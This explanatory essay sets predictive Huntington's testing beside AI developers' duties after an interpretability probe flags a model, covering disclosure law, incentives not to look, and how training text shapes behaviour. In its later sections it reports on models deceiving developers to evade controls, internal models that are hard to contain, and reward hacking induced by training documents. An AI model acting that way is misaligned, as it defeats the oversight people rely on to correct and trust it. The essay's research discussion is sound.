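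Quaid, Sims and Swenson interviewed PHAROS participants at six American sites for *Living at Risk*. Two prominent themes were that people carefully concealed their risk from others and tried to preserve hope. An untested person can still hope to have escaped the mutation, but a positive result would end that hope.

Counsellors protect this choice with a fairly slow procedure. The guidelines recommend two to four sessions over about three months before the result. MacLeod and colleagues set a minimum age of 18, encourage people to bring a companion, and suggest delaying the test for someone with a serious psychiatric condition. They also ask the laboratory to withhold the result from the counselling team until shortly before the appointment, so that it cannot influence counsellors in earlier sessions. In the UK, counsellors do not recommend for or against testing.

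Some people want the test immediately and regard counselling as an obstacle. *Ethics in genetic counselling* explains that clinicians usually insist on counselling because the test brings no medical benefit, so they have to be sure that the person's consent is valid. The article adds that the guidelines are hard to justify fully on the evidence. Almost everyone in the outcome studies went through some version of this counselling, so the studies cannot show how people would cope with a result given without it.

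The right not to know is hardest to protect within families. Suppose a woman's grandfather had Huntington's disease and her father does not want to know his own status. He has a 50% risk and she has a 25% risk. If she tests positive, he must be a carrier too, because she could only have inherited the expansion through him. If she tests negative, his risk falls, but only to one in three:

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

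The numerator is the chance that he is a carrier and did not pass on the expansion. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that he is not a carrier, in which case she was certain to test negative. MacLeod and colleagues ask counsellors to make every effort to reach a solution that both people can accept, but they do not forbid the test.

Insurance gives people another reason to avoid a result. According to a primer for physicians, *Huntington's disease*, British insurers may ask about a predictive Huntington's test if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover. In the United States, a 2008 law stops health insurers from using genetic results to set premiums or refuse cover, but it does not apply to life or disability insurance.

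Avoiding the test may not prevent discrimination, though. *Perceptions of genetic discrimination among people at risk for Huntington's disease* (2009) surveyed 233 symptom-free people in Canada, 167 of whom had taken the test. About 40% reported some discrimination, most often by insurers. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic discrimination of people with family history of Huntington's disease* attributes this to family history rather than test results. Someone who declines the test still has to answer an insurer's question about a parent's illness.

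### Why a developer has no right not to know

A person who declines the Huntington's test mainly affects their own future. No treatment is proven to delay the illness, so it will come at the same age either way. By contrast, when a developer declines to run a probe on a chatbot, users may follow dangerous advice or lose data, and they never agreed to the developer skipping the probe.

Medicine also limits confidentiality when other people are at risk. In 2009, doctors in London found that a patient had Huntington's disease, and he refused to let them tell his pregnant daughter. She later learned of the diagnosis, tested positive and sued. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, a duty that arose because they knew something that mattered to her life. She lost because the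 court found that they had not breached it.

A developer whose probe gives a warning is in a similar position. Its first duty is to investigate even a weak warning, because it is often the only party with access to the model's activations. Withholding the model from release requires more evidence, because a false alarm then does more harm.

A developer that announces only that a probe has flagged a model could mislead the public, much as a genetic counsellor could mislead someone by giving them a repeat count without explanation. A useful disclosure would include the probe's error rates on comparable models, the results of further tests, and what remains unknown. The developer could give the details to a regulator or an independent evaluator before it was sure enough to warn the public.

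### What the law requires after a warning

No European or Californian law specifically covers probes, but both jurisdictions regulate the largest developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. These duties apply before anyone is harmed, so a provider could not simply ignore a credible internal warning.

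The Act's duty to report serious incidents is narrower. It covers events that have led to harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An alarm from a probe would not qualify by itself. But the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

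Most of the incidents on California's list involve actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This still requires behaviour, so a reading of the model's internals would not trigger a report on its own. But these developers must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that took a warning seriously in private but publicly described the danger as negligible could break the law.

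Neither law automatically bans the release of a model that a probe has flagged. A smaller company that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices would usually fall outside the rules for the largest developers. Its duties would come mainly from contracts, product safety rules and ordinary liability law.

### A reason not to look

If duties begin with knowledge, a developer can avoid some of them by not probing its models. People who want a large life insurance policy have a similar incentive to avoid the Huntington's test, because someone who has never taken it has no result to disclose.

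The developer's incentive is stronger when others would bear most of the harm. Let G be the harm that acting on a true warning prevents, as before, and let D now stand for what acting would cost the developer in delay, repairs and bad publicity. Let a be the share of G that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, through lawsuits or lost customers. If the test itself costs almost nothing, looking benefits society when G is greater than D, but it benefits the developer only when

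a · G > D

Suppose G is 10, D is 4 and a is 0.2. Society gains 6 from each true warning, but the developer spends 4 to save 2. A developer that cared only about its own costs would not run the probe, even if the probe were perfectly accurate.

Real developers have motives that the simple formula leaves out. Many of their staff care about safety, and a scandal could destroy a company. Several laboratories also publish research on their own models' faults, which the formula would not predict. But the formula shows why a more accurate probe would not necessarily lead to more testing.

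Lawmakers can weaken the incentive not to look by judging a company on what it should have known. Under American consumer product rules, a firm must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the regulator assumes the firm knows what a reasonable firm in its position would know. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has a similar effect. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but showing that it never looked would not be enough.

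A court probably would not yet expect every company to use probes, because the Maryland team's monitor needed so much calibration. If a cheap and reliable probe became standard, a company that chose not to use it would have a much weaker defence.

Another approach is to reduce the penalty for disclosure. American pilots who accidentally break a rule can report it confidentially to NASA within ten days and usually avoid a fine or suspension. A similar arrangement might encourage developers to run probes and share the results. It would need limits, or a company could report a known danger to protect itself and then release the model anyway.

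### Knowing without agreeing what to do

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The worries came from internal tests, rather than probes, in which these models had been hard to contain or control.

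Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Declining to release a model protects people only from the risks of public use. A model that is hard to contain could still do damage inside the company, where staff might use it to write code or run experiments. The company also loses income while it holds the model back, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime.

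The Axios report describes what employees believe and does not establish how dangerous the models are. It is still useful for judging probes, because the staff had seen troubling behaviour and could not agree on what to do. If the only warning came from a model's activations, they would have less evidence, and colleagues who wanted to release the model could reasonably reply that it had not done anything wrong.

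The public is in a worse position because people outside the companies cannot examine the models. California's law gives some protection to employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. An employee might struggle to show that a tendency detected only by a probe poses a specific enough danger.

### Predictions that change the outcome

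A prediction can also affect whether it comes true. According to *Genetic tests as prophecy* (Mertens and Clarke, 2025), this happens only if someone believes the prediction, someone responds to it, and that response affects the outcome. The prediction is self-fulfilling if the response helps bring about the predicted outcome, and self-defeating if the response prevents it.

After a bad genetic test result, doctors want to keep the predicted disease from developing, as when surgery prevents cancer in a woman with a BRCA1 mutation. If AI developers retrain every model their probe flags and keep no untreated copies, the probe may look less accurate the better the retraining works, because fewer of the predicted failures will occur.

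A bad result can also make things worse. Mertens and Clarke discuss people who seek the Huntington's test because they have noticed slight clumsiness or memory lapses. They may have been working hard to hide these symptoms. After a positive result, they may become depressed or stop making the effort, and the family may conclude that the test brought on the disease. Relatives may also start to notice mistakes they would once have ignored, so the person can seem worse even if the disease in the brain has not changed.

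Research on APOE, a gene with a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, provides better evidence of a direct effect. Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues compared healthy older adults who knew their APOE result with others who did not. Among people with the risky variant, those who knew rated their own memory as worse and did worse on a memory test. The study did not randomly assign people to learn their result, and a poor score on one test does not mean someone has dementia, but the findings suggest that a warning can impair performance before any disease does.

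A probe's reading cannot affect a finished model in this way, because the reading does not reach the model unless someone puts it into the prompt or training data. It could affect the next model, though, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, including research papers and news reports about AI systems that misbehave.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects how models behave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants shrank these differences but did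 not remove them.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), had a similar result with a narrower behaviour. Researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude tends to exploit flaws in how training scores it. The models became more inclined to exploit such flaws, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of how to do so. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most severe effects.

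Both teams used large numbers of documents written for the purpose. One company's report that a probe had flagged its model would be a tiny part of the next training set, so its effect would probably be too small to measure. Thousands of articles repeating the story might have more influence, especially if they named the model and its successor had the same name.

Published experiments can affect how later models behave. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) describes early versions of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes responded to test prompts as if they were in a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive behaviour. Transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data. Researchers can reduce this risk without keeping their findings secret by putting a distinctive string of characters in files that contain examples of misbehaviour. Developers can then recognise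 the files and leave them out of training. This works only if every developer filters for the string and people who copy the text also copy the string.
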